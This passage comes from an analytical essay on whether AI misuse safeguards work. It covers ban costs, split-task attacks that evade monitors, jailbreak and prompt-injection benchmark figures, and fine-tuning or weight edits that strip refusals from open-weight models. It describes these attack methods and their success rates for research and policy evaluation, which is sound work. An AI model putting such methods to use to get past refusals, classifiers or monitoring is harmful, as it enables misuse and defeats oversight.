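Bans might have been a much larger obstacle. If each account had lasted for 40 probes, the smaller attack would have used up 16,500 accounts. If a new account cost one dollar to set up, the total bill would have risen from $330 to nearly $17,000, and at ten dollars it would have been about $165,000. These account prices are invented, but they show that when accounts are banned, whether an attacker can afford the attack depends mainly on the price of new accounts, because queries stay cheap. The Institute notes that repeated flags on a standard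 account would probably lead to a ban. Nobody has published a test of the same attack on standard accounts, so how far it would have got is unknown.

A large organisation might still manage it. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning as training material for Alibaba's own models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take a little over five hours. One of the campaign's two main pools held nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic moved to the other. Most of the traffic concerned software and similar tasks, which weapons classifiers are not designed to flag. Anthropic would presumably have banned the accounts much sooner if they had kept probing those classifiers.

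The attacks on the two classifier systems also took skill. The UK AI Security Institute spent months developing them, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the work, even with the Institute's help. The Institute withheld the code and some details, so the few hundred dollars covers only running the attack, not building it.

The Institute doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem, and advises providers to monitor for suspicious patterns across their traffic instead of judging each interaction separately. Hundreds of thousands of related probes should be easier to spot than a single probe, possibly even when they come from many accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed countermeasures to this attack, but the Institute's announcement gives no results for them.

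### Attacks that fit within the budget

The attack that He and colleagues built from parts of earlier ones needed only about five calls per success on GPT-5. If a provider closed accounts after 40 probes, an attacker using it could get several harmful answers from an account before losing it, and might no longer need it by then. Attackers can also experiment on another model, so that the provider sees only the finished prompt.

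Monitoring is less effective when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor linking one user's separate conversations reduced this kind of misuse, but that attackers could still often defeat it. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies against attacks split across accounts that the provider can't connect. None of the policies could stop the attacks without blocking too many legitimate requests.

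Some of the relevant requests may never reach the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Each company then sees only part of the operation. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they share what they find with other companies, but this usually happens after one company has become suspicious.

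How much these gaps matter depends on how many answers an attacker needs. OpenAI says it is less worried about a single response getting past one layer of its biological and chemical safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make that help harder to get. This reasoning seems sound for a project that takes weeks of laboratory work, but it is much weaker for a threatening letter or a short piece of malicious code, where one successful answer may be all the attacker needs.

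In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out how a company could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. They acknowledge the same limit, saying that this argument is difficult to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. They assume in their example that the company can fix a serious weakness within a month, which would be too slow if someone with a universal jailbreak could do large-scale harm in a few days.

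### What does it cost to come back?

Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans by how much time they add to an attacker's project. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and would use Q of them a day. The project takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. The company then compares the time with safeguards to estimates of how long potential attackers are willing to keep trying.

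Suppose a project needs 40 answers and gets two a day, so it takes 20 days. If each answer takes five probes and each account lasts for 40 probes, the attacker will use five accounts. If each replacement account takes three days to arrange, the four replacements add 12 days. They add no time if the attacker already has spare accounts, so E(r) depends heavily on how hard it is to obtain new ones.

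Clymer and colleagues suggest estimating what bans add by testing them separately from the other safeguards. In the main test, the people attacking the model keep their accounts, but the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team tries to get past the identity checks, and the time it needs determines the penalty. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use, such as buying stolen identities. This design is sensible because constant bans would otherwise leave the first team little time to look for jailbreaks. The company in the example is hypothetical, though, so there are no measured times.

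Reported cases suggest that some banned attackers return quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned. Companies report the cases they notice, so these reports can't show how many banned users give up or return undetected.

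Stolen credentials are a harder problem because the provider has already approved their owner. Anthropic found that a lone hacktivist had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The activity appeared to come from the legitimate customers, who also paid for it. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Litan said of OpenAI's identity checks for organisations that account verification was "just not enough" when criminals can hijack a login. Litan recommended monitoring accounts for abnormal behaviour.

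An account may also have many users. One that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated them as a single user could have mistaken their unrelated questions for parts of one plan, or missed one customer's dangerous project among the others' ordinary work.

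### Who bears the cost?

A provider can link conversations only if it keeps some record of them. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores none of their data, usually to protect confidential material. Anthropic found people using such services to hide their activity, and argues that safe access to advanced biology will require at least basic data retention. OpenAI still offers these agreements, but says on its cybersecurity page that it applies additional checks to individual requests from these customers. Checking individual requests preserves more privacy than retaining data, but presumably makes it harder to detect misuse spread over time and across many conversations.

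Identity checks link a user's name to the record of their conversations. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and problems at work, and some would stop asking if they had to show a passport first. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to fear a leak or a government demand for data. Some people have no suitable documents. Checking every user would burden hundreds of millions of people to inconvenience a small number of attackers, some of whom would use stolen identities anyway.

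Requiring identity checks only for the most dangerous capabilities seems a better trade-off than requiring them for all use. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security researchers help that it withholds from ordinary accounts. Applicants must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The key makes it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account, which would be more useful to them than a new one.

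The process can still go wrong for legitimate users. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member who had been in the programme since April described having to move to a personal account because their work address didn't support the new security requirement. They completed the identity check on the new account, but OpenAI then told them that it couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common such failures are, but researchers who lose access may have to stop work that protects other people, and independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them.

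Anthropic's appeal figures give a rough idea of how often it bans accounts by mistake. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is just over a tenth of the appeals but less than 0.4% of the number of accounts banned. The true share of mistakes could be higher, since some people never appeal and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some appeals.

### What providers don't publish

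The total number of bans is weak evidence of how well enforcement works. Anthropic studied the techniques of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but says these were only the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Neither this count nor the total number of bans shows how many malicious accounts the company missed, or how long the banned ones had been active.

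In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use its models beyond their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. A company that reported only its response time would therefore leave out most of the delay. Because these were contractors and not ordinary customers, the case is at best a loose guide to how long misuse typically lasts before a ban.

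Outside help seems to matter in other cases too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says its investigation of a group in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. Companies could publish the share of serious cases that their own monitoring found first, which would give outsiders some idea of how much it misses.

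*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats a monitor's catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate as a key measure. The two rates need to appear together because malicious accounts, like harmful requests, are rare. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, a monitor that catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 110 honest accounts for every malicious one it catches. The provider would need human reviewers or further evidence before banning anyone, and its protection would depend on that second step.

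Providers could test rate limits, monitoring and bans together by hiring testers to attack from ordinary accounts that can be banned. They could report the median number of probes and the median time before a ban, and how long each tester took to regain access. For real violations, they could publish the time between the first known violation and the ban, with separate figures for spam, resale and serious misuse.

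Attackers would learn something about the thresholds from such figures. But the provider can change a threshold in minutes, so it is closer to one of Kerckhoffs's replaceable keys than to a secret design. A provider could also wait several months to publish its results and change the settings first.

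## Have the models themselves become harder to break?

If a model's safety came entirely from classifiers, rate limits and bans, a new model would be as easy to break as an old one with those controls switched off. To check this, testers need to use the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for both models. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions, and the ones that come closest are about prompt injection.

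### Prompt injection within 15 attempts

Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies to build a benchmark for prompt injection. In a public competition, participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The first version has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Each new model is tested on the same attacks, and its score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

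Anthropic published results from this version in July 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5. In September, it published results from a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The July figure for Fable 5 comes from a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | 1 attempt, July | 15 attempts, July | 15 attempts, September |
|---|---|---|---|
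| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 1.0% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

In the July column, Opus 5 was less than half as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Sol scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so not every company's models are improving between generations. The July and September columns can't be compared. The rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 both more than doubled in September, and it seems this was mainly because the new attacks were harder to resist.

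In July, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

The choice of attacks may explain part of it. A model does worse against attacks designed for it, and the competition's participants had been attacking particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic therefore warned in July that Gemini's score wasn't comparable, and in September it left such models out. Opus 5's score of 2.0% measures how well it resists attacks developed on other models. Someone who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably succeed more often.

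By September, Anthropic required outside testers to keep its standard classifiers on, but not its safeguards against prompt injection. The classifiers sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded about equally often against the older model (0.06%) and Fable 5.1 (0.07%), so diverting requests probably did little to lower the overall success rate. Both rates are very uncertain because they rest on five successful attacks in more than 7,000 runs.

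### The same models against a better attacker

Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practises on earlier Claude models in the test scenarios. Without safeguards, Shade's success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5 in coding tasks, and from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use. A separate browser test, with attacks by professional testers, showed a drop from 31.5% to 3.70%. These are large improvements for a single generation.

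Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded in 91% of attempts on Opus 5, while the older version had succeeded in 2.68% with the same classifiers on. Part of the rise could have come from the classifiers, which by then were sending some of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic says that attacks also succeeded on Opus 5 itself.

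Opus 4.8 wasn't in the stronger test under its own name, but the results for Fable 5.1 give an idea of how it did. All the successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that its classifiers had sent to Opus 4.8. Those requests were about 64% of the total, and the overall success rate was 56.87%, so the rate on Opus 4.8 must have been nearly 90%. The stronger attacker therefore seems to have broken Opus 5 about as often as Opus 4.8, even though the older attacker had found Opus 5 to be 12 times harder to break. The comparison is rough, because the requests sent to Opus 4.8 were the ones that looked most like hacking.

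Some differences between models remained. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Sonnet 5, far fewer than on Opus 5, although the older attacker had succeeded in only 0.3% on Sonnet 5. Anthropic regards the new test as much easier for the attacker than real conditions, since real attackers don't usually know the setup they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Neither 0.56% nor 91% is therefore a good estimate of how often Opus 5 would fail in ordinary use.

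Some of Opus 5's resistance also depends on letting it reason before it acts. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the newest Claude models think. The reported attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 0.39% in July, but the corrected rate in September was 3.57%, compared with 0.18% with thinking. Opus 4.8's rate without thinking was 6.21%, so a customer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may keep less than half of the improvement over Opus 4.8.

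### 7,826 harmful requests

A model that ignores injected instructions may still help a malicious user. In Anthropic's July tests, Opus 5, working as a coding agent without extra safeguards, refused 89.00% of malicious requests, about the same as Opus 4.8's 89.42%. The requests were direct and included no attempts to get around a refusal.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreaks on a much larger scale, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study began in June 2026 with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

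Two of the attacks were tested on all three models. One was TAP, the search attack that did well with few calls in He and colleagues' comparison. The other rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without using feedback.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
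| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

When Franco left out attempts that produced an empty reply, TAP succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5. Empty replies can't count as harmful, and 44% of the attempts on Fable 5 produced one. With those attempts included, Fable 5 appeared less than half as vulnerable as Opus 4.8.

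An empty reply may mean that the model declined to answer or that a classifier blocked the exchange, and the study's results don't distinguish between the two. The security company Reco found a similar pattern in its own tests, where 61% of Fable 5's responses were empty, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained its refusals. Blank responses suggest a filter outside the model, but they don't prove that one was responsible.

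Fable 5's hacking classifier can't account for most of its empty replies. Hacking requests made up about 9% of the attempts in Franco's comparison, so even if every one had received an empty reply, they would account for only a fifth of the total. Without the hacking category, the combined success rates would be 5.4% for Opus 4.8, 3.0% for Fable 5 and 8.9% for Fable 5.1, which leaves the models in the same order. The classifier may matter a great deal within the hacking category, where attacks succeeded in 9.24% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.28% on Fable 5.

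Counting only attempts with a reply may also understate Fable 5's resistance. If the model or a classifier left the most obvious attacks unanswered, a larger share of the remaining attempts would be convincing, which would raise their success rate. The difference in the models' own resistance to TAP probably lies between the two sets of figures. Running the same attacks on Mythos 5, which has Fable 5's weights but no hacking classifier, would narrow that range.

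Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, perhaps partly because Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by a similar factor, but TAP's rate less than doubled while persuasion's rose 18-fold. That argument is not conclusive, because the newer attacking model could be better at persuasion in particular.

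Anthropic's own tests also suggest that Fable 5.1 has become somewhat less resistant to harmful requests from users. In those tests, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. But Fable 5.1 seems to have become more resistant to hidden instructions, as it has the best score of any Claude model on the prompt-injection benchmark.

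Even among jailbreaks, some success rates fell and others rose. TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, the two attacks together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any topic in the study. A company that tested Fable 5 and assumed the results would hold for Fable 5.1 would have missed these changes.

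Older attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way, such as by encoding it or wrapping it in a standard template, now almost never work. Franco also tried these about 47,000 times on each of the first two models, and they succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk mentioned earlier, Davies said they needed about ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement but says every system the Institute tested remained vulnerable.

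The ratio probably overstates how much harder the second model was to break. The team broke the first in ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, but the seven hours they spent on the second included searching for an attack that worked. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and safeguards differ a lot between companies. Among the latest models at the time of the talk, some took the team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

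The time also doesn't show how much the model itself improved, because the Institute attacks the whole service. Davies attributes the gains to targeted investment, part of which went into classifiers. The Institute warned against using its times for Fable 5, given earlier, to compare models, so they aren't good evidence of further progress.

Davies was more confident that the improvement had not come from models getting smarter. Some researchers had expected that it would, because a smarter model would understand what an attacker was trying to do. Davies compared the results of an attack competition with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models did tend to be harder to break, but the relationship was weak. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

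### Do smarter models resist better?

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger relationship. The researchers used language models as attackers and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, covering 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' own refusals. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human persuasion and trial and error. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

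More capable attackers succeeded more often. Their success rate declined gradually as the target's capability approached that of the strongest attacker, then dropped rapidly once the target was more capable. After the researchers excluded four unusually robust early Llama models, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable the targets were.

For each target, they fitted a curve that depends on the gap between the two models:

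logit(ASR) ≈ a + b × gap

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Here logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), which converts a score between 0 and 1 to a scale with no upper or lower limit. The constant b measures how strongly the success rate responds to the gap, and a sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. If both score 60% on MMLU-Pro, the gap is zero. If the next target scores 80%, the gap becomes about −1 and attacks succeed less often. If the attacker then improves to 80% as well, the gap returns to zero and the success rate returns to its earlier level, provided a and b haven't changed.

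On this account, stronger attackers cancel the advantage a target gets from being smarter. Anyone can download a new open-weight model and use it as an attacker, so a model that stays in service for a year becomes easier to break even if it doesn't change. Franco's study used open-weight attackers with 27 billion and 32 billion parameters. They were small enough to run on Franco's own graphics cards and could still break some of the best commercial models. A more capable attacker would probably have done better.

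Targeted safety training works differently, because it lowers a. Its benefit remains when attacker and target improve together, although a large enough gap between them can outweigh it. The four early Llama models fit this explanation. They were less capable than many other targets but harder to break, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest heavy safety training was the reason. Later Llama models were no more robust than their capability would predict, so a developer can lose this advantage from one release to the next.

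The two studies disagree less than they appear to from their R² values of 0.097 and 0.83. The competition that Davies describes used human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues assign human attackers an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, well above their strongest model attacker's score of about 62%. When the attacker is more capable than nearly all the targets, the curve is fairly flat and differences between targets matter little. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. But people can use AI models in their attacks, so their capability won't stay fixed either.

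Panfilov and colleagues also couldn't separate the effects of capability and safety training, because newer models usually have more of both and companies don't publish how much safety training they do. Anthropic's browser test shows that a more capable model can be easier to attack. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 but only 0.93% on the less capable Sonnet 5. If general capability were the main defence against prompt injection, Mythos 5 should have resisted more attacks than Sonnet 5.

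### The newest models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports misuse results for two models released in November 2026. Single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rate on Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. These tests measure how well safeguards prevent misuse, so the results can't be compared with the prompt-injection scores or used to judge how well the models resist attacks on their own.

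They also cover only the first attempt. At a 1.4% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have at most a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, though one who adapts could exceed that.

Anthropic's November releases are again two versions of one underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A fair comparison with earlier models' own resistance to attack would use Mythos 5.2, the version with lighter safeguards.

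### Can prompt injection be both unsolvable and improving?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. This pessimism is reasonable because an agent has to read untrusted text to do its job. Training can make it better at distinguishing that text from its instructions, but no one has shown how to guarantee that it always tells them apart.

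The optimistic view rests on the falling success rates. Both views can be right, because attacks may succeed less often even if nobody can remove the underlying flaw. If 1,000 agents each read one planted text, the July single-attempt rates imply that about two would be hijacked if they ran on Opus 5, and 31 if they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates this low substantially benefit the agents' users, although an attacker who needs only one victim would probably succeed in both cases.

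The falling rates are weaker evidence about a determined attacker with a particular target, who can keep trying and look for attacks outside the benchmark. The 91% success rate on Opus 5 came from this kind of effort, helped by practice on the test scenarios. For a company deciding whether to let an agent handle payments, that result deserves more weight than the 2.0%.

### What failed attacks can prove

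A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule a weakness out, because another try or a different attack might work. Many failures are stronger evidence, but they still leave room for a low success rate. By the formula for independent attempts given earlier, if n attempts all fail, we can rule out success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. If those attempts were independent, they rule out success rates above about 1.5%, but not a rate of 1%, at which about ten in every 1,000 attempts would hijack the agent.

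Even that limit assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers deliberately look for different ones. Testers can't try every possible input, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of just 20 tokens.

Scoring can also miss successful attacks. In Franco's study, the judges saw only answers that a first automated scorer had flagged, so any harmful answer the scorer missed counted as a failed attack. About a fifth of the confirmed successes began with refusing, cautious or educational language and then gave the harmful content, so a reviewer who read only the opening lines would have marked many of them as safe.

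Failed attacks are more informative when testers report their skill, the time they spent, the number of attempts and what they could see of the defence. A seven-hour search by a team that has broken every model it tested is better evidence of a model's resistance than thousands of attempts with a fixed list of old attacks. To compare two generations of models, testers need to retest the older one whenever they improve their attacks. Otherwise, the newer model can look worse because the attacks improved, or look safe because the attacks are out of date.

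## What protection is left once an attacker can change the weights?

The attacks described so far leave the model unchanged and rely on finding an input that gets past its training. Someone who has the weights can change the model itself. A jailbreak may fail on the next request, but a model altered to stop refusing answers plainly worded requests from then on. The attacker can also share copies with people who couldn't have made the change themselves.

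### Refusal goes, knowledge stays

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Safety training comes later and changes little of that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compared the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around existing abilities, which a little more training can remove.

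In 2023, several groups removed the refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning them on small sets of harmful examples. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, so an attacker can suppress refusal by editing the weights, without any training. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) explain that both methods work because the abilities that refusal was hiding are still in the weights.

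*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five with special defences. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, scored from 0 to 1 with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with; one version of Mistral scored 0.64 before tampering. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 after tampering that used only 64 harmful examples.

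Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged is of little use to an attacker even if it complies with every request.

As a test, OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra training brought the refusal rate on these requests to nearly 0%, while the model kept its general abilities.

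### Fine-tuning through a provider

A fine-tuning service falls between a hosted chatbot and a downloaded model. Customers can change how the model behaves, but the provider keeps the weights, sees the training data and can refuse to run the tuned model.

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 105 models that researchers fine-tuned as a provider would, each on 1,600 harmless examples. Refusals weakened, but the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests. A provider could therefore fit a probe to that activity before the customer's fine-tuning and use it to screen requests afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning does much less damage than deliberate attacks. On the harmfulness scale that Hossain and colleagues used, Llama-3-8B-Instruct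 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Deliberate attacks through a service can be quick and cheap. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied a technique in which a model updates its weights for a single query, answers it and then discards the changes. No provider offered this, so they used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab. They tested 50 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each, using the same settings as on their own computers without adjusting them for the service.

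| Model | What the attacker trained it on | One reply, 5 steps | ASR@10, 5 steps | One reply, 10 steps | ASR@10, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Other harmful requests | 26% | 86% | 81% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | The request itself, with a target reply | 40% | 88% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other harmful requests | 18% | 56% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | The request itself, with a target reply | 46% | 86% | 69% | 100% |

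The attacks failed on both models when they used fewer than five steps. By ten steps, the first attack, which cost less than two dollars, had made GPT-OSS 120B give at least one harmful answer to every request. A third method, which trained the model only on the wording of the request, had no effect on either model.

Qwen3 8B's fall to 2% probably means that too much training spoiled its answers. Overtrained models often gave an agreeable opening followed by nonsense, and a standard automated judge marked all 50 examples of such replies as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues added a check that counts these replies as failed attacks, which makes their success rates more trustworthy than most figures from automated judges.

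GPT-OSS 120B is an open-weight model, so an attacker could have made the same changes without the fine-tuning service. The experiment matters more for closed models, because customers who buy fine-tuning on one may be able to use it to bypass the model's safety training. The study does not show that the same number of steps would be enough on a larger closed model.

### What can the provider screen?

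A provider can check the customer's training examples before training on them. This should catch openly harmful data, but researchers have built training sets that pass such checks and still make a model harmful. The provider can also test the model after training, even if the data looked harmless.

Antonelli and colleagues propose a test of this kind based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model rates a piece of text. Training a model to comply with harmful requests makes harmful answers more likely, so their perplexity falls. The provider keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer, and measures the perplexity of those openings before and after the customer's training. The score is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, and the provider investigates if the score exceeds a threshold.

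On four small models, the test caught every harmful training request and flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. Each model faced only about 49 harmful requests, so by the 3/n rule the true miss rate could be around 6%. Nobody has to read the customer's data to run the test, which would help businesses with confidential material. But Antonelli and colleagues did not try attacks designed to evade the test, and they expect some would succeed.

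A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can keep its classifiers and account-level monitoring running around the customer's version of the model. It can also mix safety examples into the customer's training or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these last two measures depend on central control of the fine-tuning, so they don't protect a model that people have downloaded.

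### Training a model to withstand changes

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to build in any resistance before release. In TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates malicious fine-tuning, measures the damage and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. RepNoise, from the same year, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise, so that later training has less to build on.

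Papers on these defences often reported that the defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked them, the best withstood several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Two groups tested one of the defences, TAR, in 2024 and 2025 and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing worse. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison for those reasons and because it takes so much computation.

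The later tests by Hossain and colleagues support that conclusion. On the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the worst attack reached 0.76 instead of 0.88. But TAR had already reduced the model's accuracy on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. Most of the other defences had almost no effect on malicious attacks.

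These defences tend to fail because the attacker can choose a method the developer didn't train against. TAR and a later defence called SEAM are designed for an attacker who uses fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) edited the weights directly instead, and found that defences of this kind are susceptible even to such simple attacks.

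Proud and Fram found that training models to keep refusing after direct edits did not protect them against fine-tuning. After direct edits, these models still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the test questions, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. Fine-tuning removed the refusals from both kinds of model within eight steps, the smallest number they measured.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, also defend against direct editing. They gradually switch off the parts of the network that refusal depends on most and train the model to refuse without them, so that refusal no longer depends on a few easily removed parts. This reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 90%. They don't try to defend against malicious fine-tuning, so an attacker who can train the model can still use that easier method.

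Some defences work against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every tuned defence still left the score at 0.82 or higher. Defences like Booster could be useful when customers fine-tune on carelessly collected data, but they don't justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without its refusals.

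### Removing knowledge after training

Removing a model's refusals would gain an attacker little if the model no longer had the dangerous knowledge. "Unlearning" methods try to remove that knowledge from a finished model. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested several of these methods on harmless stand-ins: facts about geography and films, and the ability to program in Perl.

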